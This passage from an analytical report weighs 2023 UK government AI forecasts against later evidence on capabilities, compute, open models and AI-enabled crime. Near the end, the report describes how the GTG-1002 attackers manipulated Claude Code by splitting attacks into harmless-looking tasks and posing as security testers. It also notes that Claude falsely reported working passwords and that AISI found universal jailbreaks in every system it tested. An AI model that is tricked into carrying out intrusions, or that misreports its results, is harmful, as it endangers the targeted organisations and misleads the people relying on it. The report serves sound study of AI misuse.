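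METR found that other reasonable curves could lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. If that reduction applied to Claude Opus 4.5 on top of the full 20%, its horizon would still be about two and three-quarter hours, more than forty times GPT-4's. The corrections make the size of the improvement uncertain, but agents clearly improved enormously.

The horizon is harder to interpret for ordinary work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the tasks are tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the whole piece of work than when automatic tests scored it. The human times also come from people new to the project, so an experienced employee may need much less time for a two-hour task. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*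 (2025), a separate analysis of METR's data, points out that reinforcement learning also works best on tasks with automatic scoring. METR's tests may therefore favour the skills that developers were training most heavily.

### Whether progress slowed

The security assessment judged it "unlikely" that the pace of development would slow by 2025. METR's measurements point to an acceleration. The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 on the original tasks. On the revised tasks, it doubled every 131 days for models released since 2023 and every 89 days for those released since 2024.

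Some of this acceleration may come from using human task time as the scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data without assuming that tasks become steadily harder for AI as they take people longer. They found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rises again. A modest improvement could therefore take a model from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, but going from 30 minutes to five hours would require a much larger improvement. The leading models' horizons passed through the two-to-30-minute range during 2024 and early 2025, when METR's trend steepened.

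A second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, does not depend on human working times. The research organisation Epoch AI produces it by combining results from dozens of benchmarks. A statistical model estimates how hard each benchmark is and how capable each AI model is, which lets Epoch compare models tested on different benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The index relies heavily on mathematics, coding and other subjects with answers that are easy to check, so it may overstate the acceleration in AI as a whole. But neither measure shows a slowdown, and the forecast was correct at both cut-offs.

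Continued rapid progress was less certain than it looks now. GPT-4.5 disappointed many users, and without reasoning models the slowdown forecast at 30% might well have happened. DSIT had argued, with good reason, that a problem with one source of progress was unlikely to stop it, because there were several, including algorithms, hardware, spending and work done after pre-training. That is roughly what happened, though DSIT did not foresee which source would matter most.

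People who follow the field closely also underestimated the pace. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR researcher reviewed forecasts they had made on 14 January 2026 for the rest of that year. A month later, the forecasts for software engineering already seemed "much too conservative".

### Better models and practical use

The security assessment was inconsistent about practical benefits. Its summary stated that productivity and innovation "will accelerate" in many sectors, but a page later the assessment said it was unclear how far better models would lead to "significantly improved practical applications by 2025". The second statement had no probability attached, but it was more interesting because high test scores do not guarantee that a tool is useful at work.

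The best evidence comes from experiments that compare people with and without AI. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), published just before the summit, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave realistic tasks to 758 management consultants. On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it completed 12% more work and finished 25% faster. On a business problem that the researchers had chosen to be too hard for the model, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. DSIT cited the study as evidence that AI could improve consultants' work, but its text left out the second result. GO-Science was more careful and advised readers to treat early productivity claims with caution until other researchers had replicated them.

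Later experiments with programmers also had mixed results. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui et al., 2025) combined three trials, at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, covering 4,867 developers. Those randomly given access to an AI coding assistant completed 26% more tasks, and less experienced staff gained the most.

METR found the opposite in a smaller trial in early 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker et al., 2025) describes the trial, in which 16 programmers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI tools. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it. Afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

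DSIT had described a limitation that helps reconcile these findings. The models lacked detailed knowledge of particular companies, projects and bodies of code, which much real work depends on. METR's programmers had years of such knowledge, so they had little to learn from the AI, and checking its work took time. People with less experience have more to gain. In an AISI trial, people without a scientific background tried to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable set compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

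The drafters were right to be doubtful, because the gains at work were much smaller and less consistent than the rise in test scores. Still, by the end of 2025, AI had become a significantly better practical tool for programming and for some kinds of expert advice. The trials also lag behind the technology, since most of the developers studied by Cui and colleagues used tools from 2022 and 2023, and METR's trial ended before the best agents of 2025 came out.

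### Biotechnology and materials

The security assessment also described it as a "realistic possibility", meaning a 40–50% chance, that by 2025 generative AI would speed up the development of some related technologies, such as quantum computing, new materials, telecommunications and biotechnology.

The evidence is strongest in biology. AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended questions each in biology and chemistry, on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory technique. People with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first beat the biologists in early 2024, and by 2025 the best scored about 61%, 1.6 times the biologists' score. In late 2024, models began to produce workable instructions for complex experiments, and AISI had some of these tested in a laboratory.

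Models still had trouble completing a whole piece of research. AISI asked them to design plasmids, the small circles of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. The models could find the right DNA sequences in online databases but often failed to join them in the correct order. Even so, AISI thought AI might help shorten the design work from weeks to days. Speeding up this one laboratory step would still fall short of speeding up biotechnology as a whole.

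The most striking evidence from materials science was discredited. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a widely reported 2024 paper, claimed that researchers at a large company had discovered 44% more materials after they began using AI. In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the author had been a student, announced that it had no confidence in the data. One smaller but more reliable result came from Microsoft researchers, who used MatterGen, a generative model for crystals, to propose a new material with a chosen stiffness. A laboratory made the material, and its measured stiffness was within about 20% of the target. MatterGen is a specialised system, so this result counts towards a forecast about generative AI but not one about frontier AI.

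Whether the forecast came true depends on what "accelerate" means. Generative AI clearly made some tasks in biotechnology faster, and the forecast required progress in only "some" technologies. But nobody had shown by the end of 2025 that new treatments or materials were reaching use sooner because of it. Because the forecast was close to 50%, the choice of meaning makes little difference to the Brier score, which is 0.30 if the event happened and 0.20 if it did not.

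## Compute, data, money and who would build the models

DSIT attributed progress in AI to more computing power, more data and better algorithms. It expected these trends to continue for several years, and most of the 2023 papers' forecasts about costs, competition and open models followed from that. If more compute reliably produces a better model, the companies that can afford the most compute should have the best models.

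According to a footnote in the discussion paper, developers' spending on compute was rising by about 200% a year, or tripling. The price of compute was falling by about 30% a year, so each pound bought about 1.4 times as much as the year before. Together, these rates imply that the compute behind a leading model grew about 4.3 times a year. Better algorithms also halved the compute needed for a given result each year, so the same amount of compute went twice as far. Epoch AI later estimated that training compute for leading language models had grown about five times a year since 2020, close to the rate implied by DSIT's figures.

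### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how well a model will guess the next word from the size of the model and the amount of text it learns from. DSIT cited two versions, one from OpenAI researchers in 2020 and one that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022. The DeepMind version is:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

Here *L* is the model's average error, *N* is its number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in its training text. *E* is the error that no model can avoid, because nobody can predict every next word. Researchers estimate the constants by training many smaller models and fitting a curve to the results. Hoffmann and colleagues put *α* at about 0.34 and *β* at about 0.28.

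Training a model takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations (FLOP). A developer with ten times the compute therefore does best to make both the model and the training set about 3.2 times larger. The formula predicts that this will cut the avoidable error by about 30%. Cutting the remaining avoidable error by another 30% takes another tenfold increase in compute, which is why costs rise so quickly. A developer can also fit the curve on cheap models to estimate the result of an expensive training run before paying for it.

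DSIT cautioned that the scaling laws only forecast how well a model predicts the next word, which tends to correlate with average benchmark scores but doesn't show which new abilities a larger model will have. The laws had held over many orders of magnitude, but DSIT was uncertain how much longer they would hold.

GO-Science listed four events that could make the approach falter: a shortage of compute even at the leading laboratories, a plateau in the scaling laws, a lack of high-quality training data, and slower or lower adoption than expected. It gave no probabilities. None of the four had stopped progress by the end of 2025, but developers came closer to some limits than to others.

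### Ten times the compute

GO-Science expected the laboratories to train their next models with "an order of magnitude more compute". The table compares GPT-4 with some later models, using Epoch AI's estimates and, for Grok 4, Epoch AI's summary of key findings.

| Model | Released | Training compute (10²⁵ FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
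| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 46 | 22 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 15 | 7 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 50 | 24 |

Companies rarely publish how much compute their models used, so some of the estimates are rough. Epoch inferred several of them from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tested it on models with known compute. Epoch calls its figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative.

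The figure for GPT-4.5 is probably too low. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that the company used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, a common assumption, the total would be 6 to 27 times GPT-4's compute. So OpenAI probably made a model of the size GO-Science's experts expected, about 16 months after the paper came out.

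According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 was the first model in the GPT series to use less training compute than its predecessor. Previous generations had each used about 100 times as much as the one before. Most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute.

The tenfold forecast held for the largest training runs but not for most leading models. GO-Science did not give it a probability term from the yardstick, so it has no Brier score.

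### Whether the scaling laws reached a plateau

GPT-4.5 was the obvious reason to suspect a plateau. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Epoch analyst Josh You, who believed OpenAI had found the model worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models and saw this as "a big disaster". GPT-5's smaller training run then seemed to confirm that making models larger no longer worked.

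The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tested this with eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months in 2024. The models ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta had little time to improve its algorithms between them, so most of the difference in their scores should come from compute. tmychow fitted a curve to the scores and used it to predict how much better than GPT-4 a model trained with ten times the compute should be. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as the curve predicted.

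This is evidence against a plateau, but it isn't very strong, because GPT-4.5 came out nearly two years after GPT-4 and better algorithms may account for some of its improvement. Without them, it might have fallen below the curve.

Epoch's explanation is that developers had found a cheaper way to improve their models. Until 2024, they typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for all later training. The training methods behind reasoning models let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch's example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training could now cut pre-training to $20 million and still spend $2 million on the rest. These figures are rough, and the saving varies by task.

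On this account, the scaling laws still held, but larger training runs were no longer the best use of money. Epoch expected this to be temporary. Developers were increasing the compute for later training so fast, perhaps tenfold every four months, that it would take up much of the total budget within about a year. They would then need larger training runs again to make progress. GO-Science had assumed a plateau would make development falter, but OpenAI cut the size of its training run and still released a better model.

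### The supply of text

The GO-Science paper includes an estimate by Villalobos and colleagues (2022) that demand for high-quality language data would exceed supply by 2026. They compared the growth of training sets with the stock of text in books, news articles and similar sources. They revised the estimate in 2024, partly because carefully filtered web pages had proved about as useful as edited text, and partly because developers could train a model on the same text several times. According to the Longterm Wiki, the revised estimate is a stock of about 300 trillion tokens, which developers would exhaust between 2026 and 2032.

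Alibaba trained Qwen3, an open-weight model released in April 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, roughly an eighth of that stock. The largest training sets will reach 300 trillion tokens around 2030 if they keep growing by 50% a year, about the rate DSIT gave, or in 2028 if they double each year. The original date therefore looks at least two years too early, though outsiders don't know how much text the leading closed models are trained on.

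GO-Science had also mentioned ways around a shortage, such as images, sound and synthetic data (data that AI systems produce). Developers came to use all of these. Reinforcement learning further reduced the need for more text because it uses problems with checkable answers. But good problems are also scarce, and in 2025 Epoch listed their supply among the possible limits on further growth.

Two other risks in the paper had smaller effects than it said they might. GO-Science had described "model collapse", in which AI-written text fills the internet and models trained on it inherit one another's mistakes. Researchers produced the effect in experiments, but the leading models showed no sign of it, probably because developers filter their data and mix in plenty of human writing. The paper also warned that copyright disputes could restrict access to good data. In June 2025 an American judge ruled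 that Anthropic could lawfully train models on books it had bought, but had no right to keep a library of pirated ones. The company agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over the pirated copies, which made its data more expensive but did not cut off its access.

### Chips and customers

GO-Science's experts did not expect a lack of compute to hold back the next generation of models, and for the leading American companies it mostly did not. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. This is half the growth rate of the largest training runs, so those runs have used a rising share of the world's chips, which cannot continue indefinitely. Epoch also thinks OpenAI kept GPT-5 fairly small partly because it lacked the compute and time for the experiments a larger model would have needed.

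Chinese developers faced a serious shortage of advanced chips because the United States restricted exports. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip embargo and that money had never been an issue. GO-Science had identified the concentrated supply chain as a risk and listed trade limits on hardware among its uncertainties, but it didn't discuss how such limits might affect a particular country.

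Adoption was not weak either. A chart in the security assessment shows that ChatGPT took two months to reach 100 million monthly users, and in October 2025 OpenAI claimed 800 million weekly users. But OpenAI lost money in 2024, when it spent more on compute alone than its revenue of about $3.7 billion.

DSIT predicted that AI investment would "continue to grow rapidly" and cited a Goldman Sachs forecast of nearly $200 billion worldwide by 2025. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta alone spent more than $400 billion on capital investment that year, according to Mint's *Big Tech's spending spree is about far more than capex* (2026). Some of that spending had nothing to do with AI, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the forecast was clearly too low.

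Evidence from 2026 suggests that the industry has become more exposed to a fall in demand. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reported in June that the capital spending of five large technology companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. A shortfall in adoption would do more damage to an industry in that position than to the one GO-Science described.

### What a model costs

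DSIT put the total development cost of the most capable models in 2023 at tens of millions of pounds and expected it to reach "hundreds of millions or even billions" soon. It reached hundreds of millions within two years. Epoch AI estimated that xAI spent $490 million (about £360 million) on training Grok 4. Epoch assumed 246 million H100 chip-hours at about $2 an hour, based largely on xAI's vague public statements.

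This was almost exactly on DSIT's trend. In another footnote, DSIT assumed that spending on training compute would triple each year from the reported $50 million for GPT-4, which makes $450 million after two years. The same footnote gives a figure of $150 billion after seven years, but tripling $50 million seven times gives about $109 billion.

Whether any model cost billions to develop depends on what counts as development. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million paid for the final training runs of models it released. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and other research. OpenAI was on course to spend about $9 billion in 2025. These totals cover many projects rather than one model, but a company that wanted to do the same work needed billions.

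If most of the money goes on finding out what works, competitors that copy the answer can spend far less.

### Who would build the models

GO-Science judged it "highly likely" that "a select few companies" would develop frontier models in the near future, and named OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. This was right if "frontier" means the best models of the day. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had the strongest claims to the lead. Counted as correct, the judgement has a Brier score of 0.0225.

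The verdict would be different if the standard were fixed at the level of GPT-4. By mid-2025 Epoch had identified 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, about half of GPT-4's compute, from 12 developers in several countries. It is hard to call that group "a select few", and the score would rise to 0.7225. The stricter standard fits the papers' definition of frontier AI better because it rises as the technology advances.

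Ownership of AI hardware became more concentrated even as the number of developers grew. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. DSIT had worried that high initial costs would favour established companies. GO-Science thought it "highly likely" that universities would remain far behind industry in access to compute, and they did.

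The list of four companies has held up less well than the general forecast. Meta fell behind in 2025 when its Llama 4 models disappointed users, and by the end of the year it had not released Behemoth, the largest of them. xAI was not on the list. Elon Musk had announced the company in July 2023, and it released its first model ten days after the papers came out. In February 2025 its Grok 3 became the first model in Epoch AI's data to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP.

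The list also had no Chinese company on it, although the government invited Alibaba and Tencent to the summit. By 2025 about a quarter of all known large-scale models came from China, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, and the share was rising. GO-Science had written that the leading developers "include" the four, so the list was not strictly wrong, but it gave ministers no indication that much of the new competition would come from China.

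A more specific forecast was that "a few others" with talent and large research budgets were "likely" to enter the market within 18 months, by late April 2025. This also came true, as xAI and DeepSeek had both entered by then with models that could compete with the best. The forecast scored 0.1225.

GO-Science's paper said the newcomers "could include" Amazon and Apple, which is too tentative to score as a forecast. Amazon released its Nova models in December 2024, but they were better known for low prices than for matching the leading models. Apple released Apple Intelligence in October 2024, a set of features that ran on its own fairly small models and passed some requests to ChatGPT. Neither company has a model on Epoch's list of 33. Amazon probably had more influence as an investor, having committed $8 billion to Anthropic by the end of 2024.

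The security assessment forecast that the race to build the best model would "almost certainly" intensify. Epoch cites fierce competition, especially from Anthropic's coding models, as a reason OpenAI released GPT-5 when it did instead of spending longer on a larger model. The forecast scores 0.0006, but few people would have disagreed with it in a year when Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were all increasing their spending.

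### DeepSeek and the open-weight models

The security assessment judged open models "highly unlikely" to be more capable than the leading commercial ones by 2025. Most of the experts GO-Science consulted doubted that open models would catch up at all, because training a leading model cost too much. Both papers described it as "almost certain" that open models would improve.

DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, tested these views. In December 2024 it released the weights of a language model called V3, and on 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. By DeepSeek's figures, R1 solved 79.8% of the 2024 AIME problems, against 79.2% for the December version of OpenAI's o1. A week after R1's release, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day as investors wondered whether developers would need so many chips.

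DeepSeek reported that V3's training took 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for China. At $2 per chip-hour, this comes to $5.6 million. Grok 4's training took nearly 90 times as many chip-hours. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and its training data contained 14.8 trillion tokens. With *N* as the parameters used per token and *D* as the training tokens, the formula 6 × *N* × *D* gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a sixth of GPT-4's compute.

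Many news reports gave $5.6 million as the cost of creating the model. DeepSeek had stated that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments, which is where OpenAI spent most of its money. DeepSeek also had the advantage of coming after other developers. OpenAI claimed to have evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, the method DSIT had described with Alpaca. Even so, V3 was a real gain in efficiency. GO-Science had allowed for this possibility when it wrote that methods needing "much less compute" could change who could compete.

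R1 still did not put open models ahead. OpenAI had already announced o3, which it said solved 96.7% of the same AIME problems, and released it in April 2025. In November the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported that its open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking scored 60.2% on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online, compared with 54.9% for GPT-5. But a lead on one test does not make a model more capable overall, and the best closed models stayed ahead on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. The security assessment's forecast was therefore right at both cut-offs.

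Open-weight models still trailed closed ones, but the gap shrank considerably. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, was the first open-weight model to match the original GPT-4 fairly convincingly, 16 months after GPT-4's release. Epoch AI later found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by only three months on average, or about seven points on its index. At the recent rate of progress of 15 points a year, seven points would take nearly six months. The two estimates may differ because scores jump when new models are released, but both are much shorter than the 16-month gap in 2024.

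Mathematics provides a similar example. In November 2025 DeepSeek released the weights of a model that DeepSeek said had reached the gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had announced the same achievement four months earlier.

The experts GO-Science consulted were therefore right that open models would not draw level, but the reason they gave, high costs, was weaker than it seemed. Costs kept most organisations from reaching the frontier first, but did much less to stop a well-funded follower from getting there a few months later. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, described open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. It expected open models to stay closest to closed ones in coding, where developers have plenty of public data and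 can check answers automatically.

In its review of its 2025 research, Epoch AI concluded that new frontier abilities would probably be widely available without restrictions in less than a year, including in models that run on a personal computer. This leaves governments little time to respond to a dangerous ability before people can download a model that has it.

The gap widened slightly in 2026, to an average of four months since January, according to Epoch AI. It also varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models were about seven months behind at interpreting photographs of furniture assembly and six to seven months behind on tests of cyber ability.

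## Cyber-attacks and crime to 2025

The UK government's security assessment forecast that digital risks would be the most likely to appear by 2025 and would have the highest impact. Its examples were cyber-attacks, fraud, scams, impersonation and child sexual abuse images.

Most of the papers' crime forecasts are about the effects of generative AI, so a rise in fraud would confirm them only if generative AI had contributed to it. Crime statistics rarely record whether a criminal used a chatbot. The verdicts therefore depend heavily on individual cases and on reports from AI companies, each of which can see only what people do with its own models.

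### Unskilled attackers

The drafters judged that generative AI would "almost certainly" keep lowering the barriers for less sophisticated attackers. In their summary, they went further and predicted that these attackers would almost certainly carry out attacks that had previously been beyond their abilities.

A few cases support both versions. In May 2024, Tokyo police arrested a 25-year-old man with no professional background in computing who had used chatbots to write ransomware, software that locks victims' files until they pay. He was not known to have attacked anyone. In February 2025, Japanese police arrested three teenagers who had allegedly used ChatGPT to improve a program for breaking into mobile phone accounts. In August 2025, Anthropic described a seller, apparently based in Britain, who offered ransomware on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200 and seemed unable to build its main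 parts without Claude.

AI was decisive in these cases, though nobody knows how many others there were. The forecast was correct at both cut-offs and scores 0.0006, but few people in 2023 would have expected it to be wrong.

The companies' safeguards did not reliably prevent misuse. In every system it tested, AISI found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests. The strongest safeguards covered biological weapons, and AISI often found the others much easier to bypass.

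*Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025* also described criminals as "highly likely" to adopt generative AI "at the same rate and pace as the general population". Criminals did adopt it. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ responsible for cyber defence, judged in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024) that attackers of every type were already using AI. But no survey measures how fast criminals take up new software, so the forecast that they would match the general population's pace can't be checked.

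### Fraud, cloned voices and ransomware

The drafters gave a single rating of "highly likely" to the forecast that criminals' use of AI would make eight kinds of crime more frequent and more sophisticated: fraud, scams, impersonation, voice cloning, ransomware, currency theft, data harvesting, and child sexual abuse images. If each had an independent 85% chance, the chance of all eight would be only 27%. The drafters probably meant that these crimes as a group would become more frequent and sophisticated, which is the fairer reading.

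British fraud figures show little sign of AI. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, reported that criminals stole about £1.17 billion in each of 2023 and 2024. The number of cases rose by 12% in 2024, to 3.3 million, mostly because of purchases with stolen card details. Better chatbots should matter more in scams that persuade victims to send the money themselves, but those cases fell by a fifth. In the first half of 2025, total losses rose by 3% and losses from this kind of scam rose by 12%.

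The fall might have been larger without AI, because banks were also doing more to stop fraud. They were blocking more payments, and from October 2024 they had to refund most victims of such scams, which gave them a strong reason to prevent them. But UK Finance does not separate frauds that involved AI from those that didn't, so its totals can't support a claim that AI increased fraud.

There is better evidence that AI made deception more sophisticated. Heiding and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent personalised emails to 101 volunteers. An AI system researched the recipients and wrote some of the emails by itself, and 54% of the people who got one clicked the link. The click rate was the same for emails by human experts and 12% for ordinary junk email. The AI system was much cheaper than the experts,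 and few criminals can afford an expert for every email.

Criminals also used cloned voices and faces successfully. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about £20 million after a video call in which the other participants, including a senior executive, were fakes. AI made that fraud possible, but nobody has a reliable count of such cases, so the forecast about their frequency remains plausible but unproven.

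The forecast looks weakest on ransomware. Victims worldwide paid about 35% less in 2024 than in 2023, according to the analysis company Chainalysis. But in Britain, the NCSC dealt with 204 nationally significant cyber incidents of all kinds in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before, and a 2025 attack on Marks & Spencer cost the retailer about £300 million. The attackers got in by impersonating someone, but there is no public evidence that they needed AI to do it. In January 2024 the NCSC had been more cautious than the security assessment, calling it only "likely" that criminals' use of AI would add to the ransomware threat.

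### Child sexual abuse images

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and has it removed, publishes the most detailed counts of any crime on the list. Its analysts began monitoring AI images in early 2023, so the drafters already had some evidence.

The size of the increase depends on what the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) counts. Its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) gives a 2025 total of 8,029 realistic AI images and videos of child sexual abuse, 14% more than in 2024. Videos rose from 13 to 3,443. Subtracting the videos from both totals leaves about 7,000 still images in 2024 and 4,586 in 2025, a fall of about a third. The number of reports containing such material, each of which can include one image or hundreds, rose from 193 to 491, according to the IWF's *Reports of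 AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026).

These counts depend partly on where analysts looked. But the rise in videos is too large for that to explain, and it came as video generators were improving generally. The IWF also put 65% of the AI videos in the most serious legal category, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos it saw in 2025.

AI caused this part of the increase by definition, since the material would not exist in this form without it. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* lists 311,610 confirmed reports for the year. The 491 are about one in 635 of these, so most of the wider problem, and most of the growth in reports since 2024, had other causes. The National Crime Agency told the IWF that police were arresting nearly 1,000 offenders a month for online child sexual abuse, but that figure does not separate out cases involving AI.

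In the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026), a helpline for people worried about their own behaviour reported that 91% of callers who had viewed AI abuse images had also viewed abuse images of real children. This fits the 2023 papers' general forecast that AI would mostly amplify existing risks. The AI material also harms real children, because some of it alters photographs of existing victims and some creates new victims by altering innocent pictures.

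The eight-part forecast was right about abuse images and the quality of deception, but its claim about the amount of fraud is unproven and its claim about ransomware is poorly supported. The forecast scores 0.0225 if counted as correct, but 0.7225 if all eight parts must be right, because it then counts as a failure.

### Novel malware

The paper said criminals would be "less likely" to succeed in using generative AI to create novel malware, which is software designed to damage computers or break into them. This meant less likely than the other crimes in the same paragraph, so the forecast gives no probability that can be scored.

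The comparison was sound, and the NCSC agreed in January 2024 that malware would keep relying on human expertise in the near term and that any limited help from AI would mostly go to people who were already capable. In November 2025, Google described several malicious programs that sent requests to a language model while running, for instance to rewrite their own code. One was still experimental, and another was being used by Russian state hackers against Ukraine, not by criminals. "PromptLock", which a security company had announced that August as the first AI-powered ransomware, turned out to be a research project at New York University.

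How the forecast fared depends a little on the meaning of "novel". The ransomware seller Anthropic described sold new code to other criminals, but his methods were familiar.

### What "fully automate" could mean

One of the paper's digital forecasts was that generative AI was "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025". The paper did not define the phrase, and some hacking needed no human help long before 2023. The WannaCry worm of 2017, for example, spread between hundreds of thousands of computers with nobody directing it. But such a worm repeats the same fixed method, so the forecast only makes sense if it is about work that worms can't do, such as studying an unfamiliar network, choosing a way in and changing plans when something fails.

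Even then, "fully" could mean several things. An AI system might do nearly all the technical work while a person approves the important steps. It might go from a named target to stolen data without any approval. Or it might do this so reliably, even against well-defended organisations, that skilled hackers were no longer needed. The standard also depends on whether success in a laboratory counts.

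If it does, evidence against the forecast appeared in January 2025, before even the early cut-off. *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Execute Multistage Network Attacks* (Singer et al., 2025) tested language models on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 computers. On their own, the models nearly always failed. With an added program that turned their general instructions into exact commands, they achieved at least part of their goal in nine of the ten networks. But the researchers had built the program for this purpose, and the simulated networks had no staff to notice an intruder.

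### The GTG-1002 campaign

The closest real case came to light ten months later. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) labels the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

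The attackers built a framework around Claude that split each operation into small tasks, each of which looked like ordinary security work, and passed them to several copies of the model. They also told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing their clients' defences. Claude then examined the targets' systems, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords, and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value.

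Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the "tactical" work. People chose the targets and approved the move from examining a system to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords to go further, and the final choice of what to take. In a shorter summary, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. In one of its two examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours on a database and a person spent five to 20 minutes. In both, the person accounted for at most about 14% of the combined time.

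It is less clear what the 80–90% is a percentage of. The full report limits it to tactical work, which excludes choosing targets and directing the operation, while the summary applies it to "the campaign". Neither seems to count the work of building the framework, which people did and which presumably took far longer than a few minutes. Anthropic inferred the split between human and AI work from the speed, number and pattern of requests, and did not publish the calculation.

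Claude also made mistakes that a competent hacker would not. It claimed to have passwords that did not work, and it presented public information as a secret discovery. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The operation mostly used ordinary, freely available security programs rather than new malware, which supports the 2023 forecast of where AI would help least.

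### What outside experts disputed

Anthropic was the only source for nearly all of this. Within a day of the announcement, a columnist at SC Media pointed out that disclosures of state espionage usually come with statements from government agencies or victims and analysis by independent researchers. Anthropic named no victims. A day after publication, it also corrected its summary, in which it had written "thousands of requests per second". The peak was thousands of requests in all, often several per second, which is a much lower rate but still too fast for a person.

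Others questioned the company's motives. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open models out of existence. Anthropic does gain when people believe that its models are powerful and that closed models are safer. But it was also admitting that spies had manipulated its product into attacking governments, which it seems unlikely to have invented.

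The most useful objections were to the word "autonomous". In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, said the operation looked like "a hybrid model", with AI running the process under human direction. She doubted the 90% figure and thought existing scripts could have produced similar savings. Seun Ajao, who teaches data science at Manchester Metropolitan University, found many of the details believable but suspected that Anthropic had overstated the autonomy. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks "trivial" but found it new and worrying that the AI was largely coordinating the work.

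Neither Anthropic nor any of the three thought the process was fully automated, but they disagreed about how much people still did. That disagreement matters a great deal for defenders but less for this forecast.

### AISI's cyber tests

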